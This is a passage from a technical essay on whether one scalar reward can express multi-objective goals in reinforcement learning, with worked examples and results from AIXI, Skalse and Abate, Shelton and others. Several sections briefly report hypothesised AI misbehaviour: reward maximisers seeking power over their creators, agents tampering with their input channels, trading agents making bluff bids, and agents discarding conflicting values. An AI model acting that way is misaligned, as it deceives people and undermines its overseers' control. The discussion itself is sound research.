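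The square root of a total does not, because it rises too steeply near zero. With γ = 0.95, if the first unit of a signal arrives at step 101, it raises the tally from 0 to about 0.0059 and the square root from 0 to about 0.077, so r′ has to be 13. The later the first unit arrives, the larger the reward must be, with no upper limit. A sudden jump in u is worse. A penalty of 100 that takes effect at step 101 requires a reward of about −16,900. The totals are still correct in these cases, but many learning methods work badly with rewards of such different sizes.

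### Two levers

A small game separates the effect of the observations from that of the reward. The agent makes two pulls, choosing lever A or lever B each time. Lever A gives a reward of (1, 0) and lever B gives (0, 1). The goal is to maximize the smaller of the two components' totals, so the agent should pull each lever once. The table gives the total reward for every sequence of pulls under three choices of reward.

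| Pulls | Totals | First signal only | Equal weights | r′ from the tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, A | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, B | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the designer uses the first signal as the reward and shows the agent the second as an observation. The agent observes everything that happens, including that the second total is still zero. It pulls A twice because that brings the highest reward, and it scores 0 on the goal.

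No weighted sum of the two signals can make a mixed sequence the single best choice, because a mixed sequence always earns the average of what A, A and B, B earn. With equal weights, every sequence earns 2, so the agent has no reason to prefer the good sequences to the bad ones. With unequal weights, pulling the same lever twice earns the most.

Now let r′ be the change in the smaller total. The first pull earns 0 because one of the totals is still zero. If the first pull is A, the tally is then (1, 0). Pulling B next raises the smaller total from 0 to 1 and earns 1, whereas pulling A again earns 0. An agent that can see the tally can pull either lever first and then the other, for a score of 1.

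With the same reward, an agent that cannot observe its past does less well. If it also cannot tell the first pull from the second, it has to pull A with the same probability p each time. The chance of getting one of each is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Its best policy therefore averages only 0.5, because the agent lacks the information to act on the reward, even though the reward is correct.

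The two failures differ in size when the game is longer. With 100 pulls, the best possible score is 50. A blind agent that chooses at random averages about 46, because its totals are usually nearly equal. An agent that sees everything but receives only the first signal as its reward pulls A a hundred times and still scores 0.

In the two-pull game, an agent that remembers its own actions doesn't need the displayed signals, because it knows what each lever pays. Remembering its actions is not enough when the payoffs are uncertain. Suppose lever A pays only half the time and the agent has four pulls. The best plan fixed in advance is to pull each lever twice, which scores 1 on average. An agent that sees the signals can pull A twice and then adapt. If both pulls pay, it pulls B twice and scores 2. If only one pays, it pulls B twice and scores 1. If neither pays, it pulls A once more and then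 B, with an even chance of scoring 1. These cases have probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so the average is 1.125. Seeing the signals therefore raises the average score by 0.125, but only for an agent whose reward depends on both totals.

Observing a signal gives the agent information but does not make the signal part of its objective. Only the reward determines which policy is best, and the agent will use its observations to maximize that reward.

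### Giving AIXI a utility function

AIXI meets the conditions of the proof unusually well. Its policies take the whole history as input, so it can keep the tally itself. If u is computable, adding the calculation of r′ to a computable environment produces another computable environment, and AIXI already considers all computable environments. But AIXI does not know u at the outset and has to infer from experience how its rewards depend on the signals. Because it favors short programs, it initially gives a simple u more weight than a complicated one.

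Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, build the utility function into the agent instead. Their version of AIXI assigns a utility to every interaction history, and the environment needs to send only observations. The usual discounted sum of rewards is then one utility function among many. Part of their motivation is safety. They think an agent that maximises an external reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose, and they want users to be able to specify the agent's goals directly.

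They require the utility function to be continuous, so events far enough in the future can change a history's utility only by a very small amount. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, the agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes a certain action. The reward is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100, so the agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but if it waits forever, it earns nothing. Neither the telescoping construction nor a second reward signal would give this goal a best policy.

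For continuous utilities, the construction works on whole histories as well as on tallies. Over an infinite history, the changes in utility add up to the utility of the entire history minus that of the empty one. A single reward can therefore express any goal in Wyeth and Hutter's class, provided that the reward can depend on the whole history, is not discounted and can take any value. Standard AIXI is more restricted because its rewards come from a fixed set and its discounts are fixed in advance. A built-in utility function mainly changes where the calculation is done. Wyeth and Hutter put the combining code in the agent, while the commenter who conceded the point in the forum discussion had put it in the environment.

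Their work also reveals an implicit choice in the telescoping reward. Some of the programs that AIXI considers eventually stop producing inputs, and no algorithm can identify these programs in advance. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next input can therefore add up to less than one. The shortfall can be interpreted as the chance that the interaction will end, which some researchers describe as the agent's death. Under this interpretation, the agent needs a utility for histories that end early.

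Under the telescoping reward, an agent that stops after step t has collected u(g(t)) − u(0), as if the tally at that moment were final. This does no harm in the lever game, where stopping early can never raise the score, but it is a serious flaw for the delivery robot. If the robot loses a point for every minute, breaking down at the start of the shift leaves it with 0, more than it would get for completing any shift. The designer can correct this by including in the state whether the shift is complete and making u lower by, say, 500 until it is. The robot then earns 500 points when it finishes, so a completed 60-minute shift brings a total of 440. So u has to account for unfinished tasks as well as finished ones. A vector reward would have the same flaw, so it does not favour either side of the dispute.

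Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the interpretation matters. The agent chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 has an expected value of 1, and always choosing action 2 has an expected value of 2/3, so the cautious policy is better.

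They also propose another interpretation, in which the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next, and the agent assumes the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation gives zero reward at every step, and this method produces the same values as treating the missing probability as death. But here every step gives a reward of at least 1. The agent assumes that it will keep receiving this minimum, which adds another 2/3 to the value of action 2 and brings it to 4/3, so the riskier policy is now better. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that pessimism is the right response to ignorance, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

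All of these goals depend on the agent's inputs. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that such an agent would, if it could, tamper with its input channel to observe good things instead of bringing them about. A LessWrong post, *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, replaces the sum of rewards in AIXI's formula with a function U of the agent's actions and the program q that represents the world. In principle, U could count all the broken parcels, including those that no sensor reports. But whoever writes U would have to specify what a broken parcel looks like inside any program, which is much harder than keeping a tally. Using several reward signals would not prevent tampering, since an agent that can tamper with one input can presumably tamper with others.

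### How many values the reward needs

The forum exchange began with the idea that a reward might have to be a very large number to replace many signals. Catt's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, supervised by Hutter and Joel Veness, considers the opposite extreme, a reward that can only be 0 or 1. The theory of AIXI does not specify which values the reward may take. Catt shows that a Bayesian agent, one that updates a set of weighted hypotheses as AIXI does, can learn just as well with binary rewards as with any others.

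This is possible because we can replace a reward of 0.7 with a random reward that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The average stays the same, and only the average matters when ranking policies by their expected total reward. Rewards outside the range from 0 to 1 must first be shifted and rescaled to fit. This preserves the ranking if every policy runs for the same number of steps. If some policies end the task sooner, the shift adds different amounts to the policies' totals and may change which one is best. The lever game needs no adjustment because r′ is already either 0 or 1.

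Catt's claim is about the agent's performance in the limit of unlimited experience. Replacing a steady reward of 0.7 with a random 0 or 1 adds noise, and an agent with limited experience may need many more steps to detect a small difference between two actions. The thesis also reports that in some situations binary rewards cannot capture the required information.

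## The case for several reward signals

The fullest reply to "Reward is Enough" comes from Vamplew and colleagues, twelve researchers whose paper appeared in a journal in 2022. They accept that maximising reward can produce intelligent behaviour but deny that a single number is the right form for the reward. Three of them also made the case on a forum in January 2022. There, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, recall that they gave a talk on multi-objective learning in 2015, after which Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad abilities.)

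They mainly criticize an agent that receives one number and learns nothing else about its objectives, so some of their objections are weaker against moving the extra signals into the agent's observations.

### A dent in the trade-off curve

Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but point out that the best compromise may be one that no weights select. Suppose the delivery robot can follow any of three policies: the hurried one, with a return of (−40, −2); the careful one, with a return of (−60, 0); or a middle one that takes 54 minutes and breaks one parcel, for a return of (−54, −1).

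All three are Pareto-optimal, which means no available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. Their returns form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front.

If we plot the returns with time on the horizontal axis and breakages on the vertical axis, better results lie up and to the right. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The best policy is the last of the three points that this line touches as it slides up and to the right. The straight line between the hurried and careful policies passes through (−50, −1). The middle policy lies four minutes to the left of that point, so for any weights, the sliding line passes it before reaching one of the other two.

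The arithmetic confirms this. If a minute has weight 1 and a broken parcel has weight w, the scores are

hurried: −40 − 2w

middle: −54 − w

careful: −60

The hurried policy beats the middle one whenever w is below 14, and the careful policy beats it whenever w is above 6, so the middle policy is never the best. If the middle policy took 46 minutes, it would lie beyond the line and win for any w between 6 and 14.

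An owner may still have good reason to want the middle policy, the one in the dent. With the 100-minute penalty for a second breakage, it scores −54, which is better than both the careful policy and the hurried one.

A defender of scalar rewards can answer that the telescoping reward, calculated from a running tally, gives exactly these totals. The dent is therefore a problem for weighted sums, not for scalar rewards in general.

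Choosing between policies at random also fills the dent if the owner cares only about averages over many shifts. A robot that tosses a coin each morning between the hurried and careful policies averages 50 minutes and one breakage, which beats the middle policy. This helps explain why *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* concludes that researchers often don't need to compute the whole Pareto front. But if the penalty applies to each shift separately, the coin toss averages −100, and the middle policy is much better.

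In their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues also consider nonlinear rewards, using the example of an agent that has to maximise one objective while reaching a threshold on another. They argue that something outside the agent must add up the signals and give a single reward at the end, because a total that has passed the threshold may fall below it again. Such rare rewards would slow learning. The telescoping reward avoids this problem because it can give a bonus when the total crosses the threshold and take it back if the total drops below it. They also ask why the agent shouldn't learn from the signals directly if it has to see the total anyway, and this objection is harder to dismiss.

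An agent that relies on the tally needs its reward signals even after it has stopped learning. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a small example. An agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal chances, and then chooses between an action that gives (4, 0) and one that gives (0, 4). The goal, as in the lever game, is to maximise the smaller total. An agent that knows its tally always picks the missing component and scores 4. Without the tally, it picks wrongly half the time and averages 2. Needing rewards after training can be awkward for a robot that trained in a laboratory where thermal cameras and motion sensors measured its rewards, since that equipment may not be available where the robot is deployed.

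Vamplew and Foale suggest replacing the missing signals with a learned model's predictions. In the example, though, the model would predict the average, (2, 2), from which the agent cannot work out which component is missing. If the agent could instead take a route that always gives (3, 3), it should do so. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent on the model's predictions from the start if the real signals will not be available later. The need for continued rewards comes from the nonlinear goal, so a scalar agent with a telescoping reward needs the same tally. Vamplew and Foale instead describe this need as a difference between multi-objective and conventional reinforcement learning.

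### A set of policies as the solution

Vamplew and colleagues write that a scalar reward "encodes a single, fixed weighting of objectives". This is a problem for an owner who has not decided how to weigh minutes against broken parcels. Multi-objective researchers therefore look for a coverage set of policies and let her choose one.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) starts from the undominated set, which contains every policy that is best for at least one scalarisation function under consideration. A coverage set can be smaller, since it needs only one best policy for each function. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) states the condition formally. If C is the coverage set and Π the set of all allowed policies, then under the expected scalarised return, every scalarisation function f under consideration must satisfy

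max over π in C of E[f(G)] = max over π in Π of E[f(G)]

Under the scalarised expected return, f(E[G]) replaces E[f(G)] on both sides.

The set depends on what the designer knows about f. If f is a weighted sum with unknown weights, the robot needs only the hurried and careful policies, which form a convex coverage set. If f could be any function that increases with each objective, the robot needs all three policies, which form a Pareto coverage set. Some undominated policies are unnecessary. If the middle policy took 50 minutes, it would tie with the other two when w is 10, but a coverage set for weighted sums could leave it out, because at every w one of the other two is at least as good.

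The practical argument for this approach is that people can state their preferences after seeing the alternatives. According to the abstract for a University of Oxford seminar, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, combining the signals in advance forces people to define hypothetical preferences first. The robot's owner may not know how many minutes a parcel is worth, yet find it easy to choose between the hurried shift and the careful one. Researchers are still working on ways to find such sets of policies. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026), for instance, uses one policy that takes the user's preferences as an input.

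On the scalar view, using several reward signals only delays the choice of a weight between them. If an owner weighs every breakage equally and picks the careful policy over the hurried one, her choice shows that saving a parcel from breakage is worth at least 10 minutes to her. A scalar reward with a suitable weight would produce the same choice. Each policy in the coverage set is also best for some f, so a designer could find them all by training scalar agents one at a time.

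Advocates of vector rewards can accept all of this and still object to the number of training runs and to having to fix the scalar reward before training. Vamplew and colleagues claim that an agent observing only a scalar reward cannot readily learn policies for several goals at once. That claim is fair for such an agent, but a rerouted agent also observes the separate signals. It therefore has the information it would need to learn about other weightings, whether or not its algorithm uses it.

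### Where the signals are combined

A commenter made the bluntest objection on another forum post, *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert. If an agent computes a vector of values V for each action and then applies a scalarisation function S, the commenter asked, isn't it just doing ordinary reinforcement learning with the objective S(V)?

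One of the authors replied that their agents combine the objectives when they select an action, not when they receive a reward or learn from it. He thought that whether to call this "multi-objective" was a matter of semantics. A co-author added that the point at which the combination takes place affects what the agent does. Their preferred function f shows why. It exaggerates losses and gives diminishing credit for gains:

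f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Suppose one signal is +3 at one step and −3 at the next. If the agent applies the transform f to each reward and then adds the results, it gets about 1.4 − 19.1 = −17.7. If it adds the rewards first, it gets f(0) = 0. Transforming each reward separately therefore makes the agent much more cautious, and the co-author reported that it also slows learning.

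A single reward can reproduce both calculations, by giving f(r) at each step in one case and the change in f of the running tally in the other. But the paper's agents apply f to their estimates of expected future totals. At each step the agent still ranks the available actions by S(V) and takes the highest, so the commenter is right about any single decision. But when f is nonlinear and applied to expected totals, there may be no single reward whose expected total is maximised by the whole sequence of decisions.

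The co-author regarded lexicographic ordering as truly multi-objective. Under this rule, the agent compares options on the most important objective and looks at the next one only to break a tie, so it never adds the objectives together. The rule still ranks every pair of options, but Vamplew and colleagues note that no scalar value can represent some of these rankings. Anyone who defends scalar rewards by arguing that choosing between options implies ranking them therefore also has to justify representing that ranking with a number.

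### Users with incomparable rewards

Combining reward signals into a single number is especially difficult when the signals come from different people. Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes and that each resident rewards using a dial. If the system adds up the rewards, a resident who doubles all of hers doubles her influence, even though her preferences have not changed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not solve this problem, because it leaves the unit of each person's utility scale arbitrary and so does not determine how to weigh one person's utility against another's.

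Shelton therefore limits how much control each source of reward has over the policy. Each source s has one unit of effort to divide among the observations x that the agent may receive. It spends αₛ(x) on each observation and splits its vote there among the actions a in proportions vₛ(x, a). The agent's policy is the weighted average of the votes:

π(x, a) = Σₛ αₛ(x)vₛ(x, a) / Σₛ αₛ(x)

where Σₛ means the sum over all the sources present.

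A source's vote may not reflect its actual preference. Suppose one resident wants only action 1 and another wants an equal mix of actions 1 and 2. The second resident gets her mix by voting entirely for action 2. If the first resident then leaves the room and the second resident's vote stays the same, the system will choose action 2 every time, which neither resident wants.

Shelton's algorithm avoids this by learning each source's preferred policy and how much each observation matters to that source. It estimates both from the average rewards the source gave under different policies. Doubling a source's rewards changes only a scaling constant in this estimate and doesn't affect the votes. The algorithm then adjusts each source's votes to be the best response to the others' until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no source can gain by changing only its own votes. If a user leaves, the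 algorithm recalculates the votes without new learning.

Shelton tested this in two simulations. In one, an agent carried cargo to several receivers, each of which rewarded only its own deliveries. The agent could not observe whether it was loaded, and it learned to choose almost uniformly among its four moves. When one receiver dropped out, the policy changed at once to suit the others.

The other simulation had two loops that met at a junction, with a one-way door on each. One source rewarded the agent for passing through the left door and the other for passing through the right. Moves went in the wrong direction 10% of the time. Both sources used most of their votes at the junction, where those votes conflicted. The agent learned to pick a direction there at random and then go quickly around the loop.

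Adding the rewards together would not have produced this behaviour, because the agent could earn the highest total by circling one loop forever and ignoring the other source. Averaging the two sources' ideal policies would have been worse. Those policies differ along the whole stretch between the doors, so the agent would have wandered near the junction.

Shelton finds it hard to imagine a single reward that would give the same solution and still adjust automatically when a source left. A scalar reward could at least make the agent serve both sources if the agent received it whenever the smaller of the two door counts rose. But this works because one passage through a door is comparable to another. If residents set their own dials, someone would first have to decide how to put their rewards on a common scale. Shelton makes a similar decision when he gives each source an equal vote, since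 the rewards themselves don't establish that equal votes are fair.

A related difficulty arises when several agents interact, each with several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues report that games with vector payoffs may have no Nash equilibrium, whereas games with single-number payoffs always have one if there are finitely many players and actions and players can randomise. But the same guarantee applies to vector payoffs if each player applies a known utility function to every outcome before averaging, because each payoff then becomes a single number.

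### Evidence from animals

Vamplew and colleagues argue that if vector rewards are useful, we should expect to find them in animals. They distinguish evolution, which favours only reproduction, from the animals it has produced, which seek food, water, company and sex without necessarily having any idea of reproduction as a goal. Even salt intake depends on several signals, including those from taste receptors, sensations of having eaten and detectors of blood concentration.

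Vamplew and colleagues also doubt that the brain has a single reward signal. Neurons release dopamine, an obvious candidate, when a reward is better than expected, so it tracks errors in prediction rather than reward itself. They cite a model by Steven Byrnes with three kinds of dopamine signal, one for basic goals, one for carrying out movements and one for supervised learning, in which a system corrects its output against a known answer. Part of the prefrontal cortex does seem to value different goods on a common scale, but they say the relative values change with circumstances. Food, for example, is worth more to an animal when it is hungry.

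The changing exchange rates are weak evidence against a scalar reward. A designer could make a meal worth 5 to a hungry agent and 1 to a full one, and the reward would still be a single number that depends on the state. The common currency, if it exists, favours the scalar view. The separate learning systems are better evidence for vector rewards, but they show how animals learn and don't rule out a single reward that defines the same behaviour.

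Vamplew and colleagues also consider a defence of scalar rewards that the evolutionary story suggests. If selection for reproduction alone produced animals with many drives, an agent that maximises one number might likewise develop its own internal reward signals. These could speed up learning, as when a sweet taste rewards an animal long before the food has nourished it. Researchers have had some success speeding up learning by splitting a scalar reward into several related ones.

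Vamplew and colleagues answer that the agent would have to modify its own internal structure, and that designers who already know the objectives would do better to build them in. This is sensible engineering advice, but a scalar reward may still be enough in principle. They concede that scalar rewards can account for learning, imitation and basic language use. Their doubts are about abilities that involve conflicting aims, such as persuading someone while keeping their trust.

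### Safety and a test of cautious agents

"Reward is Enough" describes a hypothetical agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects and, to get more, learns to use tools, persuade people and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues see a danger in this agent, which reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. In their more ordinary example, software agents trade home-generated electricity for their owners and learn to submit bluff bids because this saves money.

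These agents are dangerous because their rewards leave out things people care about. A vector reward that left out the same things would be no safer, and a scalar reward could subtract points for harm. Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger argument, that people will find it easier to specify several objectives than one number that captures them all, and will rarely get the trade-offs right the first time. They propose a cycle in which an agent learns a set of policies, an overseer helps select one, and people review the results and adjust the objectives or the choice of policy.

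Advocates of multi-objective methods acknowledge drawbacks. Vamplew and colleagues say in their forum post that these methods generally need more computation, and they concede in their paper that the methods may not keep a superhuman system under control. Smith and colleagues add that more objectives may make an agent's behaviour harder to predict, and that an agent with conflicting values might have an incentive to eliminate some of them. They also see no way to avoid setting some relative scale between the objectives, which is what the designer of a scalar reward has to do.

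An experiment by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, shows how much the scale can matter. They applied the function f described above, which they call SFELLA, to each objective's estimated value and added the results. They call this a "soft maximin" because it prioritizes the worst-performing objective without ignoring the rest. They compared it with a plain sum and with a threshold method that secures an acceptable level of safety before considering performance.

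The agents worked in small grid worlds. In one, they carried bottles that could fall and break. In others, they had to close doors behind them or move a box without getting it stuck in a corner. Each agent received one signal for completing the task quickly and another for its impact on the surroundings. The researchers scored it on a separate, hidden measure that deducted points for lasting damage, such as 50 for each bottle left on the ground. Every agent, including the one that used a plain sum, learned separate values for the two signals, so the experiment compared ways of combining objectives and did not compare vector rewards with a scalar one.

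Each cell in the table gives two average scores over 100 trials, the first during 5,000 episodes of learning and the second afterwards. The last column shows the plain sum after the researchers multiplied the safety signal by 100.

| Task | Soft maximin | Threshold | Plain sum | Sum, safety × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 / 36.00 | 1.81 / 36.00 | 1.48 / 27.42 | 6.05 / 36.00 |
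| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 / 43.64 | 27.09 / 43.63 | 28.76 / 43.70 | 27.42 / 43.62 |
| Doors | 4.38 / 43.00 | 3.87 / 43.00 | −0.47 / 25.00 | 3.95 / 43.00 |
| Box | −10.29 / 4.36 | 10.76 / 40.00 | −14.97 / −4.00 | 10.86 / 40.00 |

The soft maximin did better than the threshold method during learning on three of the four tasks. Smith and colleagues attribute this to its continuous trade-off, since the threshold agent sometimes stopped making progress when every useful action seemed too risky. But the soft maximin did badly with the box. Its final score of 4.36 is what an agent would average by taking the safe route, worth 40, in 19 of the 100 trials and the damaging route, worth −4, in the other 81.

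The last column supports using a single reward. With a large enough weight on safety, a simple sum matched or nearly matched the best final score on every task, so none of these tasks needed a nonlinear combination. But finding that weight was not trivial, since multiplying the safety signal by 10 was enough for the doors but not for the box, where the sum still scored −4. The designer of a real robot would have to choose the weight without the hidden measure of damage that the researchers could check it against.

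## Goals that no expected total of a single reward can express

The telescoping reward reproduces any expected scalarised return (ESR), E[f(G)], but not the scalarised expected return (SER), f(E[G]). Vamplew and Foale recommend ESR if the balance between objectives matters within each episode, and SER if the agent will run its policy many times and only the balance across all the runs matters. For example, a passenger cares about her own journey, while a bus company may care about the average of thousands of journeys. When f is nonlinear, a single reward may be enough for the passenger's goal but not for the company's.

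### One pull of a lever

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers, once. Lever A pays (1, 0) and lever B pays (0, 1). The goal is to make the smaller of the two expected returns as large as possible. If the agent pulls A with probability p, the expected returns are p and 1 − p, so the policy scores

min(p, 1 − p)

Always pulling the same lever scores 0. The highest score is one half, reached only when p is one half, so the only optimal policy is to choose between the levers by a fair coin toss.

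Now replace the two signals with a single reward, worth a on average after lever A and b after lever B. The expected reward is

pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b)

which is a straight line in p. If a is larger than b, the agent should always pull A. If b is larger, it should always pull B. If they are equal, every value of p is as good as every other, and the agent has no reason to prefer the toss to pulling A. Showing the agent the two signals as observations changes nothing, because they arrive after the pull. Nor does it help to let the reward depend on the whole history, since a and b already stand for averages over everything that follows the choice.

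Maximising ESR doesn't single out the toss either. Whichever lever the agent pulls, one of its totals is 0, so every policy has an ESR of 0.

A designer who already knows that the best policy pulls each lever half the time can still produce that behaviour with a single reward. She adds a fair coin to the environment, shows the agent how it lands, and gives a reward of 1 for pulling A after heads or B after tails. This reward specifies the behaviour but doesn't express the goal, because the designer has to work out the best policy herself. If lever A gave (2, 0), the best policy would pull it with probability one third, and she would have to calculate that and replace the fair coin with a biased one.

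### Alternating instead of tossing

Defenders of a single reward can reply that agents rarely pull a lever only once. Over 100 pulls, an agent that sees a running tally and is rewarded each time the smaller total rises will pull each lever 50 times, for instance by alternating. Its totals are then (50, 50) on every run, whereas an agent that tosses a coin for each pull reaches (50, 50) only on average. Both policies have an SER of 50, so the alternating agent does equally well by the original standard and is more reliable.

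The reply works well here because taking the smaller of two totals is a concave function, which means that averaging first never lowers the score:

E[f(G)] ≤ f(E[G])

A policy with a high ESR therefore has an SER at least as high. The two criteria also converge for any continuous f if an agent repeats a task independently many times and f applies to the average return per repetition, because that average settles near its expected value.

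The substitute is acceptable if many choices share one tally and a gain on one occasion can make up for a loss on another. For example, a depot that has to serve two districts equally over a month can alternate between them, but a hospital with one kidney and two patients who have equal claims to it has no later choice that could even things out. If its staff think each patient deserves an equal chance, they will want to toss a coin, and no reward based on who gets the kidney can make the toss better than choosing either patient outright.

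Repetition doesn't always remove this problem. If kidneys keep arriving and the hospital alternates between two wards, the wards get equal numbers, but a patient who knows the rule may know that she has no chance today. Alternating also fails when the agent has to be unpredictable. A thief who has watched for a few nights can easily avoid a guard who alternates between two doors. Counting visits to each door gives the guard no reason to randomise, but the designer could use a single reward for catching thieves, which would give the guard a reason to randomise when facing a clever thief.

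### What a Markov reward can rank

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, prove theorems about examples of this kind. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, and a reward expresses the task only if it ranks every pair of policies the same way. The states, actions, dynamics and discount factor must stay the same. Policies are stationary, meaning the probability of each action depends only on the current state.

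Their definition is strict because it requires the reward to reproduce the full ranking of policies. If a task were just one desired policy, the question would be, in their words, "rather trivial", because a Markov reward can make any deterministic stationary policy optimal. They want the full ranking because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to order the imperfect policies an algorithm might produce.

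The first theorem concerns goals that depend on the expected returns J₁ to Jₖ of k rewards. A Markov reward can express such a goal only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of the k rewards. The proof uses a policy's occupancy, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state on average, with later visits discounted. The expected return of a Markov reward is the sum of the entries in this list, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so it is a linear function of occupancy. If a single reward expresses the goal, its expected return J must be the same for any two policies that have the same J₁ to Jₖ. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of J₁ to Jₖ, provided that occupancies can vary in enough directions, which Skalse and Abate also prove.

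The theorem rules out four common goals, apart from degenerate cases:

- Strict priority: apply lexicographic ordering to the expected returns.
- Worst objective: maximise the smallest expected return. (A single reward is enough if the same objective is always the lowest.)
- Thresholds: meet as many targets as possible, one for each expected return.
- Constraint: bring one expected return up to a required level, then maximise another.

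Skalse and Abate compare their theorem with a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of a group. Suppose each member has a utility function, the group has one too, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever they give every member the same expected utility. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Such a sum ignores how benefits are spread across people, which some readers will find unjust. The lever game raises the same difficulty if two people take the place of the two signals.

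Skalse and Abate explain their result by noting that some stationary policy always maximises a Markov reward, whereas when the goal is to do well on the worst objective, the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. That explanation suits ESR better than the goals in the theorem. In a Markov decision process, any policy that uses memory has the same occupancy as some stationary policy, provided the stationary policy may randomise. An agent that cares only about expected returns therefore doesn't need memory, and the even toss is itself a stationary policy. The obstacle is that the goal is not linear in the probabilities, so letting the reward depend on history does not remove it.

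Skalse and Abate's second theorem concerns attitudes to risk. Economists usually represent caution by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the amount earned. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can have a return equal to such a function of another Markov reward's return on every conceivable trajectory. Two Markov rewards that rank all trajectories alike have returns that differ only by a shift and a change of scale. Apart from discounting, a Markov reward gives the same reward for the tenth delivery as for the first, while a concave function makes the tenth worth less.

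They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one route leads to each state. The state then reveals everything that has happened, so a Markov reward can reproduce any function of the return. They put little weight on this case because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not work in any other. A running tally also puts the relevant history into the state, but it avoids both problems because the designer can calculate the telescoping reward in any environment from just the signals and the utility function. The theorem on risk therefore applies to rewards that ignore history, not to single rewards in general.

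The third theorem is about what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. One example is to always be able to return to the starting point. They represent such a task by a reward that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. An ordinary reward can express the task in any one known environment, because the designer can list the states from which the agent cannot return, but no single ordinary reward can express it in every environment unless the dependence on the transition function makes no real difference.

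Access to history does not change this conclusion. A robot that enters a storeroom and never tries the door again has the same history whether or not the door locked behind it, but it has broken the instruction only if the door locked. A vector of rewards calculated from that history would also be the same in both cases. Modal tasks are therefore a good reason to give the designer or the agent a model of the environment, but not to prefer several rewards to one.

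An earlier workshop paper with the same three classes of task was titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Its proofs concern scalar Markov rewards, but Sutton's wording of the hypothesis does not require the reward to be Markov in the designer's original states. The later paper's narrower title therefore fits the theorems better.

### Sets of acceptable policies

A designer may only want to separate good policies from bad ones, without ranking them all. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks when several Markov rewards can do this. A policy counts as good if its expected return on each reward reaches that reward's minimum.

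Miura takes an example from Abel and colleagues' work on Markov reward. An agent moves between two states and can choose action 1 or action 2 in each. The acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. No Markov reward makes only these two policies optimal, because whenever both are optimal, so are the two policies that choose the same action in both states.

Two rewards with minimums can separate the two acceptable policies from those that always or never choose action 2. Action 1 gives rewards of (0, 0), action 2 gives (1, −1), the discount factor is 0.9, and the minimum discounted totals are 2 and −8. The discounted number of times the agent chooses action 2 must therefore lie between 2 and 8. This number is 10 if the agent always chooses action 2, 0 if it never does, and between 2 and 8 for both acceptable policies.

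Each reward and its minimum divide the space of occupancies with a flat boundary, and the policies that pass lie on one side. For finite sets of good and bad policies, Miura proves that some number of these boundaries can separate the good from the bad if and only if no bad policy has the same occupancy as a mixture of good ones. When separation is possible, the designer needs at most one reward per bad policy. A single reward with a single minimum works only under the stronger condition that no mixture of good policies has the same occupancy as a mixture of bad ones. If all the policies are deterministic, several rewards can separate the good from the bad whenever no good policy has the same occupancy as a bad one.

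The guarantee covers only the policies on the designer's two lists. In the example, an agent that tosses a coin at every step also chooses action 2 about half the time, so it passes both tests, although it often chooses the same action in both states. A single reward does better if it can depend on the previous action. If it gives 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its last one, both acceptable policies are optimal and the coin-tossing agent scores lower. Miura's comparison therefore shows an advantage for several rewards only if each reward must be Markov.

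### Goals beyond expected utility

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating a goal. One formalism counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. The paper settles all 289 ordered pairs and shows that ESR and SER are not equally expressive.

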